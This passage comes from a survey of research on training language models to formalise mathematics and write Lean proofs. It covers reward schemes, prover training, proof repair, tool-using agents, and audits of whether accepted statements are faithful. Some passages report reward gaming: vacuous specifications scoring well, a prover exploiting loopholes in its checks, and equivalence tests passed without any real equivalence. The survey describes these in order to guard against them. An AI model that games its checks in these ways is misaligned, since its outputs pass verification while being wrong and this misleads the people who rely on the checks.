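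Wu, Huang and colleagues avoided this by rewarding StepFun-Formalizer only when Lean could prove its statement equivalent to the reference. A trivial statement almost never passes that test, but the method needs a trusted reference for every problem. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) points out that it also wrongly rejects many correct translations.

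An all-or-nothing reward also provides no guidance on problems where every attempt fails. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a reward with partial credit for a related task, translating descriptions of programs into formal specifications. As the larger of two models trained, the share of its attempts that failed to compile fell from 49 to 16 per cent, and the share that passed every stage rose from 18 to 45 per cent. But partial credit can bring back the original problem, because an empty specification that passes the verifier may score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* (2026) deals with this by giving zero to specifications that impose no constraint, such as one that only requires "true" to hold.

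In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reward the model separately for its final statement and for accurate criticism of its own work along the way. The model writes a statement, assesses whether it matches the problem, and revises it if necessary, all in one continuous output. Their 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 57 per cent of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Without reinforcement learning it reached 49 per cent, and a version that translated without reviewing its work reached 41 per cent.

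The model's average answer grew from 2,300 to 4,800 tokens during reinforcement learning, although the reward did not favour length. Checking one's own work is useful in almost any subject, so people worried about general capability would expect a habit like this to carry over. Chen and colleagues measured it only on formalisation.

### From single statements to whole papers

These experiments mostly translate one statement at a time, using concepts that the library already defines. Translating the proof as well is harder, even for systems that do no further training. Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*, combined several existing models that wrote and revised complete formalisations of a theorem and its proof. They scored each version on logic, mathematical content and clarity, and gave zero to any version that Lean rejected.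 After six rounds, Lean accepted all of the formalisations of school competition problems and 78 per cent of those from undergraduate textbooks. The overall scores, which include the quality judgements, were 90 and 52 per cent respectively.

Research papers introduce new concepts, and a mistake in one definition can make every later theorem that uses it wrong. Systems that translate longer texts therefore first work out the order of the material. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that extracts definitions and results from a PDF and records their dependencies, so that it can process independent items in parallel. Its developers tested it on 20 papers in mathematical optimisation. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system that translates a logic textbook in three rounds, starting with the basic types and structures that everything else refers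 to.

A good formalisation rarely follows its source line by line. In one project, the original paper used ℕ for the positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the formalisers had to add a theorem showing that certain quantities were at least 1. Formalisers also generalise definitions to suit Mathlib, replace proofs that the library does not support, and sometimes correct the paper.

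In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to make such changes. They began with 832 public Lean projects on research mathematics and kept 171 after removing incomplete or incorrect ones. They recorded 1,160 differences between source and code in these projects and made 4,076 examples from them. The most common difference was a proof that spelled out more detail than the paper. In 53 cases, the Lean version corrected its source.

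Each example gives the model the beginning of a Lean file and a passage from the paper, and the model must write the next definition, theorem statement or proof. The team used supervised fine-tuning, with the project's own code as the answer to imitate. They trained a set of parameters added to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, equal to 0.4 per cent of the total. Training used 3,256 examples and no feedback from Lean, and took about eight and a half hours on a GPU. They then tested the model on 645 tasks from 27 projects that they had kept out of training.

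| Result on the test projects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs completed | 11.2% | 20.4% |
| Statements equivalent to the project's own | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| Statements that match the paper's passage | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Statements that compile | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| Definitions equivalent to the project's own | 13.1% | 16.6% |

Only the first two changes are statistically significant. A language model judged the matches, and a second judge agreed with it on 94 per cent of its decisions about equivalence to the project's version. The scores remain low partly because each model had one attempt and could not see Lean's error messages.

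Khaitan and colleagues treat agreement with the project as the better test of meaning, because a passage may leave out an assumption that the theorem needs. But this measure penalises reasonable alternatives. In one test, the passage mentioned only elementary bounds on factorials, and the project stated its bound for (2k)! with k at least 1. The model wrote a more general bound, valid for every n!, and the judge marked it as different from the project's. Some of the nine-point gain on statements therefore reflects knowledge of what formalisers tend to write. The team concludes that the model learned the choices projects make, and that its general skill in Lean did not improve.

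Training a model to describe the changes formalisers make helped much less than training it to write Lean. The team trained another version of the model to read a passage and name the kind of change a formaliser would make, without showing it any Lean. On new projects, it did no better than always guessing the most common kind, and it wrote Lean statements about as well as the untrained model. Telling the models the correct kind of change in advance also made little consistent difference. By contrast, a version trained to write Lean on the same number of examples, 920, completed 17.2 per cent of the proofs.

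These results suggest that the training taught the model more about how to work in Lean projects than about how to analyse arguments. But a few thousand examples are a weak test of what training on a much larger scale might do. The team did not train a comparison model on code from the same projects that follows the paper closely, so the gains may come partly from seeing any research-level Lean.

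## Training experiments on writing proofs with feedback from the checker

A prover model starts from a fixed formal statement, so Lean can check every proof it writes. Unlike a translator model, it can therefore be trained without relying on a fallible judge. But almost every attempt at a hard theorem fails, and the model learns very little from a failure alone. Many of the methods researchers have tried since 2022 try to address this problem.

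### One round of training

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes several proofs of the same theorem. A proof scores 1 if Lean accepts it, and 0 if it contains an error, leaves a goal open or takes too long to check. The size of each adjustment usually comes from the same advantage formula as for translators, (reward − mean) / standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, so each successful proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If a share p of the attempts pass, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight, this gives:

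| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | |

Training reinforces a successful proof most strongly when the other seven attempts fail, which is sensible because the model has the most to learn from a proof it rarely finds. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 would not help, because the mean would also fall to −1.

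Groups of attempts with no success are common. If a model proves a theorem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight will contain no success 92 per cent of the time. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 32 attempts at each theorem, which would lower that figure to 72 per cent but takes four times as much compute.

A remedy that takes less compute is to train on theorems that the model proves only some of the time. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, measures the model's pass rate on each problem beforehand. It saves problems that the model never solves for a later cycle, and after two cycles it drops those that the model always solves. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) excludes any theorem that the model has proved more than three times. It also gives the model hints, such as a proof sketch in ordinary language or a summary of its earlier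 failures. If the model proves a theorem with such a summary, the theorem is clearly within the model's ability, so it stays in the training set without the hint.

### Expert iteration on problems of rising difficulty

In expert iteration, an older method that doesn't use advantages, the model attempts many theorems and Lean checks the proofs. Developers add the valid proofs to the examples that the model imitates in its next round of fine-tuning. The improved model can then prove some theorems that the previous version couldn't. The training doesn't use failed proofs, so here too the model learns nothing from a theorem if every attempt fails.

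OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early success with this method. The team collected formal statements of varying difficulty, without proofs, as a substitute for the improving opponent in self-play. The hardest resembled those in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems taken largely from school competitions. At first the model could prove only a few statements, but each proof it found became training data. After eight rounds it solved 41.2 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 29.3 per cent for the best earlier system.

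The model also learned to supply mathematical terms of its own. In one proof it wrote `use n + 1`, which gives n + 1 as the number the theorem requires, and then called an algebra tactic to confirm the choice. The step is like `use s + t` in the even-number proof. Infinitely many terms could follow `use`, so a prover can't list them all the way a chess program lists legal moves, and it needs a language model to propose plausible ones.

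### AlphaProof's search

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a much larger, machine-made collection of problems. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of its Gemini model translated about a million informal problems into Lean. Nature Asia's summary of the later research paper gives a total of 80 million formal statements, which would be about 80 per problem. Some were probably mistranslated, but AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, so even a false one can yield a valid proof to train on.

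AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time, using a version of the AlphaZero algorithm. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search. A single network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps a goal still needs. The program immediately runs each proposed tactic in Lean and discards any that fail, so a mistake wastes one step instead of a whole proof.

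The search forms a tree. At each goal, the program may have several tactics to choose from, and only one needs to lead to a proof. But if a tactic splits a goal into parts, as `And.intro` does, the search must prove every part, though it can work on them separately. The reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the depth of its tree. A proof that splits a goal into two parts of three steps each contains seven tactics but has a depth of only 4, so the reward favours splitting.

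NanoProof solved 50.8 per cent of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. Kripner and Straka found that in one run the program rejected 18 per cent of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal it was already trying to prove. Forcing the network to vary the first token of its suggestions raised the score on the benchmark's validation problems by 2 percentage points when the search was short.

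For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training while it tries to solve them. It generates variations of the target theorem, such as special cases or versions with an added assumption, then tries to prove them and trains on the proofs it finds. It can prove some of these variations even when every attempt at the original fails, and training on those proofs may enable it to prove the original. The process is slow, and some problems at the 2024 olympiad took up to three days, even though people had translated them into Lean by hand.

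### From informal drafts to subgoals

A prover can also get easier problems by breaking up the theorem it is trying to prove. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues introduced an influential version of this in 2023 under the name Draft, Sketch, and Prove. A language model drafts a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a formal sketch with gaps, and an automated prover then tries to fill the gaps. A sketch for the even-number theorem could be:

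```
theorem sum_is_even (a b : ℤ) (a_even : Even a) (b_even : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := a_even
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := b_even
  have h : a + b = (s + t) + (s + t) := by sorry
  exact ⟨s + t, h⟩
```

The line starting with `have` states an intermediate result, or subgoal, and `sorry` stands in for its missing proof. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the subgoal before anyone has proved the subgoal.

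The benefit grows with the number of gaps. Suppose a proof has three difficult steps, and the prover gets each one right in a fifth of its attempts. It would get all three right in only 0.8 per cent of attempts at the whole proof, so 32 such attempts would have about a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one complete proof. If it instead made 32 attempts at each step separately, which takes roughly the same amount of text, it would have a more than 99 per cent chance of completing all three. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the sketch is sound, since no number of attempts can prove a false subgoal.

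*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to produce training data. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, reasoned about a theorem in ordinary language and wrote a Lean sketch. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to fill the gaps, and could assume earlier subgoals in the sketch.

The team used the subgoals as training problems, both with and without the earlier subgoals as assumptions. The sketches also gave them complete proofs of theorems that the small prover had failed to prove in one piece. They joined each of these proofs to DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning to make a few hundred examples of a plan followed by a formal proof that carries it out. They then fine-tuned a model with 671 billion parameters on these examples and on proofs from expert iteration.

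The team then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each proof the checker accepted and 0 otherwise. They used only problems that the fine-tuned model could sometimes solve. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems, for a total of 8,192 proofs. Its proofs often didn't follow its own plan, so early in this stage the team also penalised proofs that left out planned subgoals. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

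The finished model proved 82.4 per cent of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts and 88.9 per cent within 8,192. When it wrote Lean without reasoning first, it proved 73.8 and 78.3 per cent. Reasoning increases the average answer from 762 tokens to 6,752, but it is still the better use of compute. Thirty-two attempts with reasoning score higher than 8,192 without it, and take about 216,000 tokens per problem rather than 6.2 million. Part of the gap may come from the training, since reinforcement learning used only the version that reasons.

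### Rewards for single tactics

A failed proof may contain several good steps before it goes wrong, but the usual formula gives all its tokens the same negative advantage. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use the error locations Lean reports to score each tactic separately. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's pass rate from this score and add the result to the usual advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

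In the example with two successes out of eight, the numbers are:

| Tactic | Usual advantage | Addition for the tactic | Total at its first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a successful proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

If all eight attempts fail, the usual advantages are zero, but the additions are −0.05 for sound tactics and −0.1 for faulty ones. The model therefore learns to avoid the faulty tactics slightly more than the sound ones, but it gets no indication of what would have worked.

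Lean may also report an error later than the mistake that caused it. In the even-number proof, the mistake is `use s`, but Lean reports no error until `ring`. The method would then penalise `ring`, the correct tactic, more than `use s`.

Kim and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on 10,000 samples, with a 15-second limit on checking each proof. With 64 attempts per problem, its miniF2F score rose slightly, from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent. The usual reward alone raised it to about 57.9 per cent, so the tactic scores accounted for about three more solved problems out of 244. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, neither version beat the original model at 64 attempts.

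Training with the tactic scores alone gave a miniF2F result of 56.8 per cent, almost the same as before training. This fits what the scores measure, since Lean accepts many valid steps that bring the proof no closer to its goal. Spreading each tactic's score over all its tokens gave 57.8 per cent, and letting tactics after the first error keep their own scores gave 58.2 per cent.

### Learning to repair failed proofs

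The reward in reinforcement learning indicates that a proof failed, but not how to fix it. Zhang and colleagues addressed this before reinforcement learning began. They took theorems that their prover had failed on at least once in 16 attempts, found the first faulty tactic and had the prover try again from there. When that produced a valid proof, they asked Claude to write a passage in which the writer checks the failed proof, notices the problem and considers an alternative. Their best model solved 59.8 per cent of miniF2F with 32 attempts, 2.2 percentage points more than Goedel-Prover-SFT, the prover they trained it from. That gain also reflects additional proofs and reinforcement learning.

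Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, made proof repair a separate training task. Collections of Lean proofs rarely include failed attempts, so the team started with 39,492 correct proofs and broke them. They replaced a theorem with a similar one or a tactic with a related one, or hid part of a proof and had a language model fill it in. They kept the roughly 260,000 results that failed to compile. They then trained a model to take a broken proof and Lean's error message, explain the problem and write the correct proof.

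The team fine-tuned three models and gave each one attempt to repair each of 1,835 broken proofs, based on theorems outside the training set. A general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters repaired 1.1 per cent of the proofs before fine-tuning and 27.4 per cent after. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialist prover eight times its size, repaired 26.8 per cent without this training. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 improved from 15.5 to 34.6 per cent with it.

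For that last model, almost all the improvement was on errors the team had made by mechanical substitution. Its success rate rose from 20 to 42 per cent on proofs with a swapped tactic, and from 13 to 37 per cent on proofs with a swapped theorem. On errors written by a language model, which are probably closest to a prover's own mistakes, the rate went from 20.0 to 18.5 per cent for single lines and from 19.4 to 20.8 per cent for longer passages. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to recognise and reverse particular substitutions.

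Every broken proof in this dataset has a known correction, so the model can learn from a failure without first finding a proof itself. But the method works only for theorems that already have a proof. *OProver* (2026) describes a way to gather more examples as the prover improves. Its model revises failed proofs over several rounds, using Lean's feedback and similar verified proofs from a library. Successful repairs go into the training data, which includes 6.86 million verified proofs.

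### Training agents to work with tools

In 2026 many developers train provers as agents that work on one theorem over a long session. *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The program copies the theorem into a file and gives the model seven tools for editing files, searching Mathlib and running Lean. Every edit to a Lean file triggers a check, and the model sees the errors and the remaining goals. In the team's tests, an attempt lasts up to 30 turns. It succeeds only if the final proof passes the check and its statement still matches the original.

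On Putnam competition problems, more than half of the models' tool calls in the first five turns are library searches. From turn 21 onwards, most calls edit or check the proof. A session counts as a success if it produces one valid proof, even after 29 failed drafts, so fewer groups of attempts fail completely.

The model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* has 560 billion parameters, of which it uses about 27 billion at a time. It learned to translate problems, write proof sketches and prove theorems. To produce its training examples, the developers started with the least demanding method: the model attempted a whole proof without tools, then with Lean's feedback, and finally through a sketch whose gaps it proved separately. They then trained it with reinforcement learning using the tools, but the model began to exploit loopholes in the checks, which the developers had to close.

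Zhu and colleagues trained small open models by imitation. They first used 33.7 billion tokens, mostly written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model. This material covered skills such as splitting a theorem into lemmas, comparing possible next tactics, diagnosing errors and judging informal proofs, and included recordings of sessions with tools. They then trained the models to imitate about 36,000 successful sessions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

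The table brings together scores that the two teams report. PutnamBench consists of formal versions of Putnam problems.

| System | Attempts per problem | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) | 32 | 82.4% | 3.3% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, no tools | 32 | 84.4% | 4.9% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, tools | 32 | 90.2% | 10.4% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, tools and sketches | 32 | 93.9% | 28.9% |
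| OProver-32B | 32 | 93.3% | 11.3% |
| daVinci-Prover (35B) | 8 | 94.3% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with daVinci-Prover's tools | 8 | 95.9% | 39.7% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | not stated | not stated | 87.9% |

The attempts are not directly comparable, because Meituan's developers count tool calls towards the limit of 32, whereas each of daVinci-Prover's eight attempts can include 30 turns. The rows for LongCat-Flash-Prover are easier to compare with one another. On the Putnam problems, adding tools doubled the score, and adding sketches then nearly tripled it. With up to 118 attempts, the score reached 31.7 per cent, or 41.5 per cent when the model could also break difficult lemmas into smaller ones.

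Preparatory training helped a newer model less. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by an average of 13.7 points across three benchmarks, compared with fine-tuning on the sessions alone. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the miniF2F score from 92.6 to 93.9 per cent and the Putnam score from 22.3 to 24.9 per cent. The newer model may already have learned many of these skills in its original training. Recordings of sessions made up a quarter of the preparatory material, yet on two of three benchmarks they helped more than all the exercises in separate skills.

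One of the biggest improvements needed no training. When a session grew too long for the model's memory, the program replaced older exchanges with a short record of what the tools had returned, so the model could continue. On a set of difficult algebra problems, this raised the larger daVinci model's score from 16.3 to 42.0 per cent.

The table also complicates the conclusion in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (March 2026) that skill in formal proof does not readily emerge from general reasoning. The paper based this on general-purpose models scoring well below specialist provers, but it tested the general models without tools. When neither model had tools, DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the general models, solved 5.8 per cent of the Putnam problems, more than the 4.9 per cent solved by the paper's own model. By November, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with tools had outscored the specialists that learned from its sessions.

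### Which methods would work outside mathematics

Much of this training would work for any task that can be marked automatically. Developers can sample a model's attempts at writing programs or doing calculations, score them using tests or, in many cases, known answers, and update the model in the same way. Choosing problems by pass rate, summarising failed attempts, working with tools and compressing a long session also don't depend on Lean.

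Several of these techniques came from outside theorem proving. Ren and colleagues used the reinforcement learning objective that is standard for DeepSeek's reasoning models, Zhu and colleagues drew on the training of software agents, and Wang and colleagues followed earlier work on program repair. Developers of general models therefore did not need research on provers to get these techniques.

Other techniques, such as AlphaProof's variations and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's subgoals, rely on a property of formal proof that few tasks share. If a model varies a theorem, extracts a subgoal or negates a statement, Lean can check attempts at the new problem immediately, because it needs only the formal statement to judge a proof. A new programming exercise needs new tests, and a new medical question needs someone who knows the answer.

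The parts of a formal proof also fit together reliably. Once a prover has filled every gap in a valid sketch, the theorem is proved, whereas software modules can pass their separate tests and still fail when run together. Scores for single tactics are similarly hard to reproduce in other domains, because few other checkers can confirm that each step of unfinished work is valid.

Some of this training strengthens a model's ability to plan, break a problem into parts and find its own mistakes, which is useful almost everywhere. Zhu and colleagues' preparatory training raised the average number of intermediate results in the 9-billion-parameter model's first draft from 5.1 to 9.6 on the hardest Putnam problems. They did not test whether the model also planned better outside Lean.

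Meituan's developers tested LongCat-Flash-Prover without Lean, comparing it with a general-purpose model they had built from the same base. The prover scored 97.7 per cent on a 2025 school mathematics competition, compared with the general model's 99.6. It scored 79.2 against 80.5 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, and 81.8 against 82.8 per cent on a programming benchmark. On one olympiad-style test, it was about half a point ahead in both English and Chinese. The developers concluded that training on formal proof had somewhat weakened the model's informal reasoning. However, the two models' training differed in other ways, and the developers had mixed general material into the prover's training to preserve its other abilities.

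## Audits of what the checker accepts

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the original claim, so a proof assistant can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem while the original claim is unproved or even false. Several groups have measured how often translations go wrong in this way.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. A Lean function must return a value of the right type for every input, and no natural number equals −2, so Lean uses 0 as a filler. This convention is convenient for people who know it, but a translator who forgets it can change the meaning of a theorem.

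For example, n² − 4n + 4 is never negative when n is a whole number, because it equals (n − 2)² and squares are never negative. A careless translator might write the claim and the equation behind it like this:

```
theorem never_negative (n : ℕ) : n^2 - 4*n + 4 ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
theorem is_a_square (n : ℕ) : n^2 - 4*n + 4 = (n - 2)^2 := by sorry
```

Because n is a natural number (ℕ) here, both sides of the equation can take the wrong value.

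| n | True value of n² − 4n + 4 | Lean's value of `n^2 - 4*n + 4` | Lean's value of `(n - 2)^2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The second theorem compiles but is false, since for n = 1 it means 4 = 0. A prover that tries small numbers will soon refute it and expose the mistake. The mistake in the first theorem stays hidden because Lean accepts the proof. That proof uses only the fact that every natural number is at least 0, so it would also work for n² − 100n + 4 ≥ 0, which is false with ordinary subtraction, since n = 1 gives −95. Declaring n as an integer (ℤ) fixes both theorems.

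### How often compiled statements have the wrong meaning

FormalMATH, which presents a large benchmark, reports that screening for errors in meaning rejected 60.7 per cent of the machine-written statements that had compiled. Such a figure reflects both the translator's mistakes and any made in the screening.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate whether a translation compiles from whether it is faithful. They gave eight systems 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The most successful system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, produced a statement that compiled in 87.2 per cent of cases, but an acceptable one in only 57.7 per cent.

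Three reviewers, who did not know the models' verdicts, then examined all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the check on meaning. A majority judged 54 of them wrong and the other 13 faithful. An expert checked 70 of the accepted translations and found three errors. The two models therefore accepted few bad translations from this agent but rejected some good ones.

One confirmed error involves a theorem about when a complex function has a logarithm. The function must take every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version looked elaborate but left out this important condition. It introduced a loop, never used it, and required only that some loop could shrink, which is always true of a loop that stays at one point.

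Another error resembles the subtraction example. The textbook states that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. Mathlib assigns 0 as a filler inverse to any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the agent's translation. That set does not contain the identity matrix, so the formal theorem is false. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so a person can miss this kind of error too.

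### How error messages create plausible mistakes

The agent had three tools. It could get a draft from the specialist translator Herald, search for definitions in Mathlib and on the web, and run its statement through Lean to see the error messages. Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with every combination of these tools on all 227 statements. The table gives the percentage that compiled and the percentage that also passed the check on meaning.

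| Other tools | Without Lean's feedback | With Lean's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 / 19.8 | 89.4 / 55.9 |
| Drafts | 28.6 / 24.7 | 91.2 / 53.7 |
| Search | 48.0 / 35.2 | 83.3 / 58.1 |
| Drafts and search | 53.3 / 37.0 | 87.2 / 57.7 |

Averaged over the four rows, feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points and the share accepted by 27.2. The 22.1-point difference is the increase in the share that compiled but failed on meaning. When feedback was the only tool, accepted statements rose from 45 to 127, and those that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76.

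An error message helps the agent make a statement compile, but the statement may still be wrong. If Lean can't interpret a condition, the agent can look up the correct definition or simplify the condition until the error goes away. Among runs with feedback, 82.9 per cent of those that took one or two steps ended in an accepted statement, compared with 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. Harder theorems also take more steps, so repeated repair may not be the main cause of the difference.

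Adding search partly counteracted the problem. When the agent already had feedback, search reduced the number of statements that compiled but failed from 76 to 57 without drafts, and from 85 to 67 with drafts. The number accepted hardly changed, because fewer statements compiled.

*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, which used all 1,966 exercises in a standard graduate algebra textbook. With one attempt per exercise, GPT-5 produced at least one statement that compiled for 44.1 per cent of them. Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-5 that could keep retrying with Lean's error messages, reached 95.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the meaning of every file, whether or not it compiled, and rated 45.1 per cent of GPT-5's files and 51.2 per cent of Codex's as faithful. It rated 2.2 per cent of GPT-5's files and 4.6 per cent of Codex's as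 vacuous, meaning that the statement had no real content.

Lee and colleagues did not calibrate this judge against experts, so the comparison between the two systems is more reliable than either percentage. For the published dataset, they required two people with advanced mathematical training to approve each exercise instead of relying on the judge. This was the most laborious part of the project, and they had finished 430 exercises by publication.

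### When translators become better than their judges

Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer general-purpose models. With one attempt and no tools, 94.3 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's statements compiled, as did 96.0 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.2 was the only judge this time, and it accepted 83.3 per cent of each model's statements, compared with 20.7 per cent of its own single attempts. The textbooks are freely available online, so the newer models' training data may have included them.

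In a further review, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attributed only 4 of the 54 statements that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected to translator errors. They attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge, and some to ambiguous or false textbook statements. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, but the same procedure had found 47 of 57 real errors in cases that people had already labelled.

This can happen even if the judge is no less accurate than before. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong translations the judge misses, and f the share of faithful ones it rejects. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

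e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a judge accepts 10 per cent of wrong translations and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, and the translator is wrong 30 per cent of the time, 79 per cent of the judge's rejections are real errors. If the translator is wrong 1 per cent of the time, only 8 per cent of rejections are real errors. A judge that was useful for training a weak translator will therefore be mostly wrong when it rejects a strong one's work.

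The results also bear on how far skill in formal proof transfers to other tasks. In single attempts, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had 20 to 27 per cent of statements accepted, specialist translators 10 to 14 per cent, and prover models only 5 to 6 per cent. The prover models often ignored the instruction to write only a statement and started on a proof. Their training had not prepared them even for a closely related task in the same language, though the experiment does not separate the effect of specialist training from the effects of model size and ability to follow instructions.

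In *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations*, Gießing, Satpute and colleagues (2026) used a model to match statements in the Stacks Project, an online algebraic geometry textbook, with theorems already in Mathlib. They reviewed 108 new pairs that the model had called exact matches and found 103 correct. Asking the model again, or using a larger one, corrected the other five.

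The model was less reliable when it judged two statements equivalent or one a generalisation of the other. Only 64 per cent of its equivalence verdicts and 58 per cent of its generalisation verdicts matched links that Mathlib's contributors had recorded, although some of the others may be valid links that nobody had recorded. A majority vote over ten runs did not consistently help, and Gießing and colleagues recommend that people check these verdicts. The task in their study was probably easier than auditing a translation, because a wrong match is often a different theorem altogether, whereas a mistranslation may differ from the original by one condition.

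### Equivalence tests

If a trusted formal version of a theorem already exists, a program can compare a new translation with that reference instead of with the English text. In an equivalence test, the translation passes if a prover can prove each statement from the other. A translation that only renames variables or reorders assumptions passes easily, even though its text differs from the reference.

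Min and colleagues pointed out that any two theorems pass if the prover can prove both. To prove "if R then C", the prover can ignore R and prove C from the library. For example, the even-number theorem for integers and its mistranslation for rational numbers are both true, so each implies the other and the mistranslation passes. Two statements that the prover can refute also pass, because anything follows from a false assumption.

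In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to prove that pairs of statements were equivalent when the statements had different meanings. Under two of four prompts, the model proved both directions for about two pairs in five. The kernel accepted the proofs because the implications were true. Better provers will find more such proofs, so provable equivalence will become a less useful test of whether two statements mean the same thing.

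Earlier tests restricted which tactics the prover could use and looked for the name of the assumed statement in the proof. But a proof can mention an assumption without needing it. One such test, BEq+, accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues assembled as difficult cases.

The paper's own method limits the steps a proof can use to turn one statement into the other. A proof may rearrange the logic, replace an expression using an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken a statement, for instance by dropping part of its conclusion. A program then checks that the proof term uses only these steps, apart from some recorded exceptions. A prover therefore can't pass by proving the candidate from scratch, and a stronger prover can find more legitimate proofs without making the test less strict. With a language model writing the proofs, the method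 accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and 330 of 407 equivalent ones.

Even this test can show only that a statement agrees with the reference, so a translation that copies a mistake in the reference will pass. Failing it is weak evidence of an error, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists. When Zhang and colleagues applied an earlier test to 183 pairs of accepted translations, it confirmed that 113 pairs were equivalent and could not determine whether the other 70 were.

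The same weakness affects training that rewards equivalence, as StepFun-Formalizer's did. Such a reward works only if the prover is too weak to prove both statements separately, or if another program checks how the prover showed they were equivalent.

### The Navier-Stokes mismatch

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, concludes that it can. The company released both a written proof and a formalisation in Lean.

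A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. They describe two differences in detail.

The first concerns the equation Nφ = F, where N is a kind of derivative. The paper bounds the solution φ and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorem uses the first m + 5 derivatives of F. Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions, but the Lean proof uses a series that converges faster and requires one more derivative. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and does not confirm the paper's bound.

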